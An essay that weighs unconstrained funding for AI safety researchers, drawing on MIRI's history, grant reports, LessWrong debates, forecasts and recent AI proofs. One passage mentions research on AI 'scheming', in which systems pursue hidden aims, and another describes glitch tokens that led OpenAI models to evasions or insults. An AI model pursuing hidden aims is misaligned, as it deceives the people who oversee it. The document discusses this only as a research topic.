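MIRI's most ambitious research programme, started in 2017, looked for a new basis for AI that would be easier to align than ordinary machine learning. MIRI kept most of it secret, partly for fear of speeding up AI development. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. Soares did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory.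 He also thought they had moved too slowly, given how soon very capable AI might arrive. MIRI expected to spend a little over $7.4 million in total that year, and Open Philanthropy had given $4.38 million of its income.

MIRI's decision to publish such a blunt verdict was admirable, and a group that had to renew a project grant would have found it much harder. But MIRI's secrecy limited what others could learn from the failure. In Manso's model, exploration is worth more when others can see how it turned out, and MIRI told outsiders that a line of research had failed without saying much about what it had tried.

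After two years of looking for better plans, MIRI made policy and public communication its priority in 2023. Its leaders had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and slightly more hopeful that governments would agree to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that MIRI's longer-run advantage was in research.

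A commenter on the announcement thought MIRI was giving up on theory too early. Perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original line of attack on alignment, the commenter estimated, and many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists in the late 1800s likewise spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest. The statistics support the commenter up to a point. Suppose 20 people tried independently and all failed. The highest success rate that would still produce 20 failures at least 5% of the time is

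1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

so even a fairly high success rate would be compatible with the record. Attempts that share assumptions are less informative still. Of course, the same record is also compatible with a success rate of zero.

MIRI's most visible achievement since then is a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. MIRI (2025) calls it a *New York Times* bestseller. In a post with the same title a year later, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall that a member of Congress held it up in the chamber. Donors had funded Yudkowsky and Soares to think about alignment for many years, which probably made the book possible. A donor who gave to MIRI in 2015 for mathematics may or may not be pleased, but unconstrained funding allows this kind of change.

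### Wentworth, the glitch tokens and Byrnes

John Wentworth's grant shows how a project grant can resemble patronage. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), a report on one round of grants, lists $35,000 for tools to test his natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that very different minds that study the same world will arrive at many of the same concepts, such as "tree". If so, an AI system might form concepts close to human ones without being taught them, which would make it easier to understand and direct.

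Four of the six fund managers gave Wentworth's application the highest possible score. Evan Hubinger, who wrote up the grant, liked the project but would have supported Wentworth even if he hadn't. Hubinger wanted to give researchers with a good record "a sort of tenure", so that they would feel able to pursue ideas that others found unpromising. But the grant was only $35,000, and Wentworth would have had to apply again for more.

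Wentworth has since mentored younger researchers, and people in the field often treat his judgement as a standard. He had already published the work that impressed the fund, so much of this influence probably reflects the fund's choice of a strong researcher rather than the effect of its money. His effect on other researchers is also easier to see than his effect on the safety of any AI system.

A more concrete discovery came in early 2023, when Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported that certain "glitch tokens" made OpenAI's models behave bizarrely. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads. When they asked a model to repeat one of these tokens, an obscure Reddit username, it produced an unrelated word. Other tokens led to evasions or insults. The glitch tokens had probably been common in the text used to create the token list but very rare in the model's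 training text, so the model had never learned what to do with them.

The donor behind the $12,000 grant writes in *Alignment Fellowship* that it paid for a mathematics PhD's training, and that the finding was for a while the third most upvoted research on the Alignment Forum. That is a remarkable return on $12,000, though MATS and luck also deserve some of the credit. Rumbelow and Watkins did the work at MATS, which gave them mentors and colleagues, and they came across the tokens during a planned project on finding prompts that produce a chosen output. The donor has spent most of their funds over five years and names only this result, so readers cannot tell how many similar grants led nowhere.

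Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, has had longer support. Since 2022 he has been a research fellow at the Astera Institute, a private non-profit that backs science and technology. He studies how the brain's learning and innate drives work to find out how people could make a brain-like AI safe. He publishes much of his research on LessWrong. A commenter in *Alignment Fellowship* praises a recent post of his for helping opposing camps in the alignment debate understand each other.

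Byrnes had finished his best-known series of posts by the middle of 2022, around the time he joined Astera, so its support may have rewarded that work more than it caused it. His work since then is a better test of how secure funding helps him, but few people know enough about both neuroscience and alignment to judge it.

### Writers with private patrons

Some donors support people who write about AI instead of doing research. Jenn reports in *Notes on Patronage* that rich patrons have given the blogger Scott Alexander unsolicited gifts on top of his subscription income, and that anonymous patrons pay Zvi to write full-time.

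In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), Zvi describes the funding from patrons as "essentially unconditional". The patrons share opinions in conversation but never try to influence decisions, and Zvi feels no pressure to make the work easy to evaluate to keep the money. Zvi's blog would not exist without them, so the effect of funding on output is clearer here than in most of the other cases. The blog's effect on AI safety is much harder to estimate, because a commentator mostly influences what other people notice.

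Readers cannot check whether Zvi is right about the patrons' influence. If one of them owned a large stake in an AI company, readers would not know to look for gentler coverage of that company. Zvi might not notice a bias either, because people rarely feel pressure to avoid a subject they don't want to write about.

Jenn warns that the distortions of personal patronage are not necessarily better than those of institutions, and advises accepting such money only from people one knows and trusts, and only with a good alternative in case the relationship goes wrong. A commenter who helps run Manifund describes a distortion that starts before any money arrives, as they spend a lot of time thinking about what future patrons might want to fund. Lately those patrons have been Anthropic employees, and for years the main one was Open Philanthropy, which never funded the commenter's work.

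### Programmes and grants with less to show

PIBBSS brings academics from fields such as biology and the social sciences into AI safety. Nora Ammann, who co-founded it and led it from 2021, writes in the comments on *Why I funded PIBBSS* that she "wasn't entirely happy" with its concrete research after two years. She had seen many theories that seemed compelling but came to nothing because the researchers had no experiments to check their progress against. PIBBSS then brought in more people who work with real AI systems. The successes mentioned in the same discussion include Adam Shai's use of a branch of physics to explain what language models represent internally.

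Another commenter, Adam Scholl, doubted that Charles Darwin, the engineer Sadi Carnot or the mathematician Claude Shannon had relied on quick feedback from existing systems. Lucas Teixeira, PIBBSS's research director, replied that Carnot and Shannon must have learned a lot from the industry of their day. Teixeira seems right about Carnot, who worked out the limits of heat engines when steam engines were already common. Researchers who started on superintelligence in 2005 had no comparable systems to study, so their theories could more easily stray from reality.

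Other programmes produced little that an outsider could assess. *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* lists posts on LessWrong and a website as the main external results. Dovetail had only four fellows, so the small output is unsurprising, but it is weak evidence either way. When the Long-Term Future Fund gave $85,000 to AI Safety Camp, which lets people try out safety research, it reprinted a 2019 assessment whose author was unsure whether they had seen any significant positive results from earlier camps.

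Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 of the fund's grantees, who received a total of $1.41 million, asked it not to publish reports on their grants. Grantees can have good reasons to ask, such as a sensitive subject or a young researcher's wish not to be tied publicly to one movement, but the public then never finds out if the grant fails.

### What the funds' own records can show

The fund's May 2021 report is the best public record of why funders back individuals. It covers 27 grants worth $1,650,795. By a simple count, 21 went to individuals or pairs, though a few of them were running a laboratory, a summer programme or a company. Nearly every grant had a stated purpose, such as a year of research, part of a PhD or a podcast. One exception was $200,000 for David Krueger's new laboratory at Cambridge. Adam Gleave, who wrote up that grant, noted that because the money was unrestricted,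 Krueger might use it in ways that disappointed the fund. Gleave still favoured unrestricted money because it would let Krueger make students quick offers, and it was not clear that the fund would judge the students better than Krueger would.

So Wentworth's grant and most others in the report are weak evidence about unconstrained funding. They show that small, quick grants to people with their own ideas can precede good work, but so can the project grants that scientists have always received.

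The report also came out at the time of the grants, so it mostly contains predictions. The fund looked back at results mainly when someone applied again. Tegan McCaslin, for instance, received $80,401 in 2021 after two earlier grants for independent research. The manager who assessed the application read McCaslin's finished report comparing the brains of primates and birds, and skimmed a draft comparing evolution with machine learning. The manager admired the ambition of both but thought they rested on too few data points. The manager also warned that researchers who work alone for years may lose touch with what a field needs, get too little criticism and struggle to find readers.

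This kind of follow-up misses people who gave up or moved on, because they do not apply again. Grantees' own accounts have a similar gap, since people whose grants led nowhere have less reason to write about them. *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant* describes how a software engineer with little experience of machine learning used the fund's money to study and then won a place at MATS. The fund said in 2023 that its training grants often seemed useful, but it had little data on what happened to recipients several years later.

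Even where results are public, the people who judge them belong to the same small field. Hubinger supported the case for Wentworth by pointing out that he, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski all admired the work. All three were at MIRI. The fund later agreed to pay half of Kosoy's stipend for two years, although the manager responsible relied mainly on references and had not found anyone who could explain her research in simple terms. Specialists may well be right about each other's work, but they could also admire the wrong work for a long time if nobody outside their field can check it.

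### A follow-up study that funders could run

The Long-Term Future Fund probably already has the data for a much better test. Its managers score applications numerically and fund those above a threshold. When money became scarce at the end of 2022, they raised the threshold to a level that 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year would not have met. The fund therefore supported applicants with middling scores in early 2022 but turned down similar applicants in 2023.

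Comparing these two groups directly would be misleading, because ChatGPT's release and FTX's collapse changed the job market between them. Applicants with high scores got money in both years, so they can show how much the year itself mattered:

effect of a grant = (middling 2022 − middling 2023) − (high 2022 − high 2023)

The terms in brackets are averages of any outcome the fund wants to study, such as the share of people still working on AI safety three years later. An evaluator would have to trace everyone, including those who changed careers, and ask rejected applicants whether they found money elsewhere. To judge quality, readers could rate each person's best work without knowing who had received a grant. Some readers should come from neighbouring fields, so that friends and former colleagues aren't the only judges.

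Sample size limits what such a study could find. In a two-group comparison, detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share who stay in the field would take about 170 people in each group, and the four-group version would take more. The fund received an average of 69 applications a month in 2022, so several years of its records, or the combined records of several funds, might be enough. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% in the share who make a major discovery would take more than 1,100 people in each group, which most funds in this field could not supply.

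Old records are also not enough to separate the effect of freedom from that of money, because managers give the loosest terms to the people they trust most. A fund could test the effect of freedom by telling a random half of its new grantees that they may change topic at any time without asking. The grants would cost no more, and after a few years the fund could compare how many people in each half changed topic and what they produced.

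## Arguments for and against giving AI safety researchers a free hand

Until somebody runs such a test, people in AI safety will have to argue about free grants from their own impressions of the field. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an alignment theorist who posts as TsviBT, and Ryan Kidd of the training programme MATS argued about them on LessWrong in 2024. MATS had just interviewed 31 people, mainly about whom AI safety teams wanted to hire. Funders of independent researchers told MATS that they saw plenty of talented applicants but preferred proposals in a few established directions to many speculative new agendas.

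### Three years without a plan

Benson-Tilsen thought the funders had this backwards. He had the impression that a couple of years earlier, nearly all alignment experts would have agreed that their own plans would not work and that the field was pre-paradigmatic. If so, their advice to newcomers is worth less than it would be in a mature field, because they don't know how to turn effort into progress. He also thinks most current work suffers from the streetlight effect, in which researchers study what is easy to test on today's AI systems, whether or not the answers would help control a much more capable system.

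He wants funders to support able young people for about three years, with little evaluation, while they attack the central difficulties in their own way. He would take the money from established research if necessary. He sees no sense in asking these people for a technical specification, since the funder is trying to buy ideas that nobody can specify yet. He also doesn't think a shortage of applicants proves much. He suspects that funders absorb their sense of what matters from thousands of small remarks by people they trust. If those remarks are all about established work, ambitious newcomers see no money for anything else and never apply.

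OpenAI gives a related reason for paying outsiders to explore, although it puts most of its own effort elsewhere. Breakthroughs in AI could change the alignment problem itself, and today's dominant methods might stop working as systems improve. But this supports backing several different approaches, which a funder could do with a well-chosen set of unusual project grants. Uncertainty about what works in alignment doesn't show that young people with three free years will do better.

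The case for giving theorists a free hand depends heavily on whether they can tell good ideas from bad ones without experiments. One commenter compared Benson-Tilsen to someone planning the hardest part of a climb before reaching base camp, when the parts that look worst from a distance may turn out to be easy. Benson-Tilsen replied that theorists can still rule out approaches that ignore a problem any solution must deal with. He would rely mostly on careful introspection for evidence about minds, because he did not count language models as minds and thought only human minds were available to study. The commenter considered introspection very unreliable.

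Benson-Tilsen's dismissal of language models would be hard to defend now that AI has proved theorems that experts had failed to prove for decades. But this doesn't undermine his method of ruling out routes, which needs very little money or equipment.

Kidd's main doubt was whether no-questions-asked stipends of one to three years would do much for people who lacked a mentor, useful feedback, colleagues and, where their work required it, access to the most advanced models. He also thought Benson-Tilsen's proposal sounded a lot like an exploratory PhD. A student with a hands-off supervisor can have three to five years of guaranteed funding, which is enough time to try two or more risky agendas.

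Benson-Tilsen answered that this would work only for students who could ignore the opinions of everyone around them, including their advisor. PhD students need publications to get their next job, and journals and conferences judge papers by the standards of existing fields. He knew something about a dozen or so professors on a list of those interested in AI's existential risks, and guessed that one or two of them would happily support a student who was really exploring. Another commenter could recommend three or four professors on the list, provided the professors agreed at the start to require few or no publications.

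A PhD fellowship named after Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shows how conditions on funding add up. Researchers had to have a supervisor's support, provide a technical specification of their research and submit a progress report of about one page a year. The report is no burden, but the specification is an obstacle for someone who wants to spend the first year finding out what the problem is.

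Neither commenter mentions having asked professors, so their claims about them are only guesses. Still, the complaint about publishing pressure seems right for anyone who wants to question the field's basic assumptions. An exploratory PhD can be a poor choice for a funder who wants new approaches, even if it suits the student, who gets several years of steady money.

Kidd agrees with more of the proposal than the exchange suggests. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, he defends mentoring but accepts that new researchers should not have to write competitive grant applications so early, and he wants some of them to have one or two years of unconditional funding. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, he says the ideal programme for developing people who connect theory with experiment would last 12 to 24 months. MATS's standard programme lasted ten weeks at the time, with an optional four-month extension.

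People also disagree about what earlier grants have shown. In the thread *A tricky thing about feedback on LW*, one commenter urges grantmakers to give money to anyone with an idea and ask no questions. Another, who benefited from early-career support, replies that funders have tried this many times and got no field-changing research, which is a small reason to expect less from the next attempt. But those grants were mostly for learning skills or changing careers. A third commenter thinks a proper attempt would promise at least two years of funding, with occasional mentoring, and would judge how a person's thinking was developing instead of asking for an agenda. Established researchers might each get five tokens, each paying for one person for two years.

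Short training grants are weak evidence about projects that need two years or more. Theorists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had a free hand for much longer, which makes it a better test, and its record is not very encouraging.

Benson-Tilsen, posting as TsviBT, suggests making such grants harder to game by asking applicants for "proof of novel work", meaning evidence that they have already done something about the problem that nobody else has. This filter is reasonable, although it would exclude gifted people who have not started yet.

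Kidd's point about mentors is a good objection to a bare stipend, but a cheap one to meet. Senior people are scarce in AI safety, as *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) found, so a funder could not give every newcomer a full-time supervisor. Occasional mentoring takes much less. If 100 researchers each talked to a mentor for two hours a month, the total would be

100 × 2 × 12 = 2,400 hours a year

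or less than two people's full-time work. If the mentor has no say over the money, the researcher can also ignore bad advice. Access to advanced models is harder to arrange, because AI companies control it and a researcher who depends on them is less independent.

### Working alone

Marius Hobbhahn, who had just founded the research group Apollo, argues in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that independent research is a temporary solution for a small number of people. Few people with families or established careers will take the risk, and he thinks people get more done and enjoy their work more in a team. He would give groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each for about a year, even fairly junior groups with only a "somewhat reasonable plan". He admits that founding such a group has biased him, and he has no data comparing teams with people working alone.

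Hobbhahn argues that little would be lost even if more than half of the new groups failed, because many of their members would otherwise not be working on AI safety at all. This is his best argument, and it also supports the individual grants he likes less, because little would be lost if a grant failed when it went to a theorist who would otherwise be writing software for a bank.

The more serious danger for a lone researcher is drift, which a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund noticed when assessing Tegan McCaslin's work. Someone with no critics can spend years on a mistake that a colleague would have quickly pointed out. Joining the AI safety community may not prevent this if the community itself has too few critics.

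Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field whose members often publish on their own forums, rely on a small circle of funders, and live with, date and work with each other. (Transformer's own main funder, Coefficient Giving, is part of that circle.) Some language-processing specialists complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of models keep rediscovering existing methods. One group of researchers compares studies of "scheming", in which AI systems pursue hidden aims, with the ape language research of fifty years ago, when enthusiasts read too much into what the animals did.

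Ordinary academic review is a poor source of criticism because it is slow and overworked reviewers increasingly have ChatGPT write their reviews. Unconditional funding might even make researchers more independent, since those who don't need the approval of the same few funders can disagree with them more freely. An unusual idea may also need some protection from fashion while it is still weak, but its author can have that protection and still hear criticism. A funder could pay two sceptics from neighbouring fields $2,500 a year each to read a researcher's work and respond frankly. The researcher would remain as free as before because nobody else would see the comments, and the arrangement would add 5% to the cost of a $100,000 stipend.

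### Research or advocacy

Some people who lobby for AI regulation think the field already has more ideas than it acts on. One of them estimates that US AI governance has three researchers for every advocate, and complains that there is nobody to draft a dozen good proposals as laws or win votes for them. On this view, a funder with money to spare should hire advocates before funding unconstrained research.

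A commenter on *results of an informal survey on ai grantmaking* also believes that people in AI safety greatly overrate their own community compared with the US government. The people surveyed apparently put about the same value on improving American AI policy by 5% as on giving a good grantmaker another $8.1 million. That value seems far too low, since the government can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies.

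However, the value of a grant also depends on its chance of producing the better policy. Suppose a funder values the 5% improvement at $100 million, and a $2 million grant to an advocacy group has a 1% chance of producing it. The grant is then worth $1 million, half of what it costs. With a 3% chance, it is worth $3 million, $1 million more than it costs. Nobody knows the true chance well enough to say whether the grant is worth making, because the results of advocacy are almost as hard to measure as those of theory.

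The complaint about unused ideas also applies better to policy research than to alignment research. Lawmakers could pass an existing proposal, but no company has a proven method for aligning a system much more capable than people. A pause in AI development would provide time to look for one, but researchers would still have to do the work. People who expect the search to fail no matter how long it lasts should prefer advocacy. They include the commenter who proposed two-year commitments and regards most alignment research as a waste compared with delaying advanced AI.

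Most funders face a less stark choice. Even three hundred grants of $100,000 would take under 2% of what philanthropists are likely to spend on AI safety in 2026, so they would barely reduce the money available for advocacy. Talented people are harder to divide between research and advocacy. Unconstrained grants help here, because someone who concludes that alignment is hopeless can turn to policy without asking permission, as the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did.

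### Harmful discoveries

A researcher who follows any interesting idea may find one that makes AI more capable before anyone knows how to make it safe. Hobbhahn thinks many safety agendas carry some of this risk. Researchers who build AI agents to test them also learn how to build agents, and understanding how a model works can suggest ways to improve it. He also mentions that OpenAI received a large early grant from Open Philanthropy and then became one of the main developers of advanced AI.

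He considered the risk manageable for most small groups, because in 2023 an organisation with less than about $50 million probably could not train a model close to the most advanced ones. A small group's lack of money does much less to limit the risk from what it publishes, since a rich company can use a published idea for free. Basic theory may be the most dangerous kind of work to publish. Benson-Tilsen says that thinking about minds should produce ideas for designing them, and a company could use those ideas whether or not it shared his concerns.

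AI companies already employ many people to make AI more capable, so a typical finding by one safety researcher would speed them up very little. This is a good reply for ordinary research, but it is weaker for the rare, surprising insight that free funding is supposed to produce, because an insight important enough to change alignment might also change AI more broadly.

Hobbhahn recommends asking trusted outsiders to weigh the benefits for safety against the gains in capability, and being selective about what to publish. A funder could adopt this and still let researchers choose their own problems, if they promised to show any result that might make AI more capable to two agreed people before publishing it. The promise doesn't help if the researcher fails to recognise such a result, and too much caution has drawbacks too, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's years of secrecy showed.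 But it seems a better safeguard than approving topics in advance, since nobody can predict which topics will produce surprising results.

### Forecasts for 2027

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Sentinel, another forecasting group, has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to the Nextgov/FCW article *'I was seriously wrong'*.

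If these forecasts are right, AI will overtake the best human AI researchers about a year into a three-year stipend that starts in January 2027, and the stipend will then pay someone to think for about two more years.

The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, which is a narrow basis for such a large change. Forecasts of this kind have also differed widely. In 2023 Hobbhahn started from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's public median of about 2040 for AI that transforms the world, but personally preferred to plan for 2033 or earlier. A funder should therefore expect the new dates to be wrong by some years as well, and they could be too early or too late.

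Before the 2026 forecasts, Benson-Tilsen expected a much longer wait. In *All of TsviBT's Comments + Replies*, he puts the chance of AI with fully general intelligence within roughly 10 to 15 years at 3–10%. He hoped the field would invest more in plans lasting decades, and expected regret later if it did not. When pressed for examples of what AI would not do soon, he named, among other things, inventing on its own many mathematical concepts as interesting as those human mathematicians invent.

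### What AI's proofs suggest

AI has since come much closer to doing that. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. The day before, Alman and Vassilevska Williams had published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which simplifies and strengthens an internal Anthropic model's proof that two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain basic problems are false.

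In November mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of AI. OpenAI also claims to have settled how fast computers can multiply large matrices, with an exponent of 9/4 rather than the 2 many researchers had expected, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

These results suggest human theorists have little time left. A gifted mathematician with complete freedom could have spent a career on any of these problems without solving it. Much theoretical alignment work is also mathematics, so a funder might learn more by paying for AI to try thousands of approaches than by paying one person for three years. Benson-Tilsen's 3–10% now looks far too low.

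But people had stated all of these problems precisely long before AI solved them, and a computer can check a proof line by line. Few alignment problems take that form. A computer could confirm that a theorem about switching off an AI system follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe a real system. Alignment has nothing like the exit in Lehman and Stanley's maze, so people may still have to turn a vague worry into a question that AI can answer, and notice when the answer doesn't address the worry.

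If so, human judgement about which questions matter could become the scarce part of research. Kidd once estimated how many people the field needs by assuming that AI would make every safety researcher 30 times faster. Garrett Baker objected that some research has to happen in sequence, however many people are available. The same problem arises if some of the work needs human judgement. If a share *h* of the work does, and AI does the rest 30 times faster, then

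overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ 30)

| Work that needs human judgement | Overall speed-up | Share of the remaining time that is human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23 times | 23% |
| 10% | 7.7 times | 77% |
| 50% | 1.9 times | 97% |

If judgement is a tenth of the work today, it will take up more than three quarters of the time once AI does the rest. Adding a few people with good judgement could then help more than adding a lot of computing power, provided those people can divide the judging between them.

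This advantage may not last. The AI Futures Project forecasts AI that beats experts at virtually all tasks, which would include choosing good questions. Experts' hunches are also fallible, as the matrix result showed. People would still have a reason to stay involved if AI developed better taste than theirs. They may not want an AI system to decide what counts as making AI systems safe, and they would need humans who understood the theory well enough to check its work.

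In a reply to Kidd, James Lucassen calls this the most persuasive argument he knows for supporting abstract alignment theory now, but he hesitates to rely on it. Its strength depends on how much of the remaining work requires new concepts, and on how quickly people lose the ability to check AI once its concepts go beyond their own. If people lose that ability quickly, three more years of human study will add little.

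Over the next year or two, a shortage of good judgement seems more likely than human theorists having nothing to contribute. But such a shortage would favour different people from those Benson-Tilsen had in mind. Kidd thinks people who connect theory with experiment often take years to develop. A newcomer who starts in 2027 might develop good judgement just as AI makes human judgement unnecessary, while an experienced researcher can use a free hand immediately.

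### Grants for two, five and ten years

Suppose a funder has $300,000, and human safety research will stop mattering after two, five or ten years. The money could pay three people for one year each, one person for three years, or one PhD student for six years at $50,000. Assume that each one-year project has a 5% chance of an important idea, the three-year project 25% and the PhD 35%, and that developers need another year to use the idea. The chance of an important idea in time is then:

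| Grant | Idea in use after | Two-year horizon | Five-year horizon | Ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people for one year | 2 years | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| One person for three years | 4 years | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| One PhD student for six years | 7 years | 0% | 0% | 35% |

The percentages are invented, and they favour long projects. A different grant is best in each column, so the funder's forecast matters as much as its opinion of freedom. A funder who is unsure of the horizon should prefer the three-year grant to the one-year grants if the chance of having at least four years is above

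14.3 ÷ 25 ≈ 57%

Somebody who shares the AI Futures Project's views would rarely get that high. If human research stops mattering once AI beats experts at virtually everything, even the project's slowest forecast gives a 65% chance that the work still matters at the start of 2028. For that chance to stay above 57% until the end of 2030, it would have to fall by less than 8 percentage points over three years. On these numbers, such a person should make one-year grants.

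Lucassen points out that a moratorium on AI development would make slow theoretical work worthwhile, though he would hold off on such work until the extra time looked likely. Theorists take time to train, so a funder who waits that long could lack them when a moratorium begins. A few long grants now would insure against this and cost little compared with the field's total budget.

With a two-year horizon, the best candidates for a free hand are experienced researchers who can start at once. They need quick funding decisions and a generous budget for AI models, and their most useful products may be precise questions for AI to work on and ways to check its answers. With a five-year horizon, a stipend of two or three years with an occasional mentor makes sense, including for some newcomers. Only a horizon near ten years clearly favours a long, exploratory PhD.

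A funder who finds all three plausible could start a few newcomers on two-year rolling grants and extend them, regardless of results, for as long as human research seemed likely to matter. The researchers would bear some of the risk that AI makes their work unnecessary early, but they would not have to choose safer problems to keep the money.
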